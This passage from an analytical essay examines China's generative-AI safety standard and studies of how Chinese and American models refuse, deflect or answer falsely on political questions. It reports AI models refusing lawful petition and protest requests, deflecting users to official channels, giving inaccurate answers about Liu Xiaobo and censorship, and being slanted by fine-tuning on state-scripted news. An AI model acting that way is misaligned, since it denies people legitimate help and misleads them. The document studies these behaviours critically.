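| Violations of socialist core values (8 risks) | Terrorism, ethnic hatred, promotion of violence | Subverting state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity or social stability, "false and harmful information" |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | "Other types" |
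| Commercial violations (5) | Copyright infringement, theft of trade secrets | "Other" violations |
| Violations of people's rights (7) | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health | "Other" rights and interests |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine (2) | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | Conflict with "mainstream perception" |

A single item can contain both kinds. One item covers both endangering national security, which every government tries to prevent, and harming the national image, which a truthful report on a famine or a corrupt minister would do.

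The must-refuse questions and keyword quotas cover only the first two groups. Companies need at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each in the second, but they need none for privacy or copyright. The 2024 document also told companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the list of 31 risks does not mention these dangers.

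### How Chinese models answer political questions

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, individually blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

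In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time. The researchers chose most of the subjects because China suppresses them, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models refuse in ordinary use. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and said the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate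 than the American models by this measure.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with a tighter design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

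| | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to help mobilise people more often than requests only to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6% across all three settings). They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

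When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and the foreign setting shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often, for instance by recommending official channels without refusing outright. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The Chinese standard's test counts only refusals, so it would miss them.

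American models also have this problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, nearly all American. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote every one about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so the other models' developers introduced this caution, either deliberately or by accident.

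### Missing documents or trained refusals

A model might fail to discuss Liu Xiaobo because its developer rejected the sources that mention him, because later training taught it to avoid him, or because a separate filter blocked the answer. Neither study can establish how much each contributes. Pan and Xu also warn that they have not proved regulation caused the differences.

The results suggest that a shortage of uncensored Chinese text does not fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. If it did, these models should have behaved much more like the American ones in English. They refused less in English than in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. That timing may explain its openness,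 but so may its academic origins.

The petition experiment gives stronger evidence that missing documents are not the main cause of refusals. Kimi evidently knew how to organise a petition, since it explained this for Canada. Three of the Chinese models could also tell criticism from mobilisation about 95% of the time when asked to classify the requests. These refusals therefore more likely come from later training or a filter, although Liu and colleagues do not rule out an effect of the training data.

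Sources can still change a model's answers without causing any refusals. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2 on news scripted by the Chinese state. According to Osmonbekov, after 6,400 examples its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, the model described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy. This is direct evidence that the choice of training text can slant a model, but it does not show how much of the slant in Chinese commercial models comes from their sources.

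Chinese regulators control both the data sources AI services use and what the services refuse to answer, which makes it harder for outsiders to separate the effects of the two. According to an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign that Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

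To help tell whether a model lacks information about Liu Xiaobo or was trained to avoid the subject, researchers could give it a short, accurate biography of him and ask who he was. A model that only lacked the information should then answer, as the filtered biology models did when they received the missing abstract, but a model trained to avoid the subject would probably still refuse or deflect.

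### What the limit on refusals protects

The 5% limit addresses a real problem, because a company that can lose its service over an illegal answer has an incentive to refuse anything doubtful. American schools face a similar incentive under CIPA, which has no penalty for overblocking, and few AI services voluntarily state a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. A must-answer test would also suit a service such as Clarivate's library assistant, whose filter blocked searches about genocide.

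In China, however, the limit protects only questions that the company has classed as answerable, and the company must make that choice within the state's list of forbidden content. Suppose a company classes a share s of users' questions as ones to refuse. If its service just meets both limits, the share of all questions it refuses is

0.95s + 0.05(1 − s)

When s is 20%, the service refuses 23% of all questions. If the company moves more subjects to the forbidden side and s rises to 40%, the service refuses 41% and still passes. Refusing a question about Liu Xiaobo counts as a wrongful refusal if the question is in one bank and as a success if it is in the other.

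The limit on refusals does not guarantee a truthful or balanced answer either. A model that gives only the official account of China's political system still counts as answering, and a critical account might fail the test for content that harms the national image. Models must answer questions about that image and about the heroic martyrs, so the rule may even help the state by making chatbots repeat its version of events when they would otherwise refuse to answer.

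The limit seems useful for questions about health, geography or work, which the state has little reason to censor, but it seems to have little effect on lawful political requests. A peaceful petition in support of the government is not obviously extreme or illegal, so under the standard's general rule a service should help with it. The Chinese models often refused, although Liu and colleagues may not have tested the versions that the public in China uses. In the enforcement examples that Pan and Xu quote, regulators made companies block more, and none of the examples involves a company that refused too much.

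Users can complain to regulators when a service breaks the rules, but refusing to discuss a forbidden subject is not a violation. Florida claims similarly broad power over its school libraries, but opponents can challenge that claim in court. A Chinese company could still make its own test more meaningful by having outside historians write the questions the service must answer and by publishing those questions with the results.
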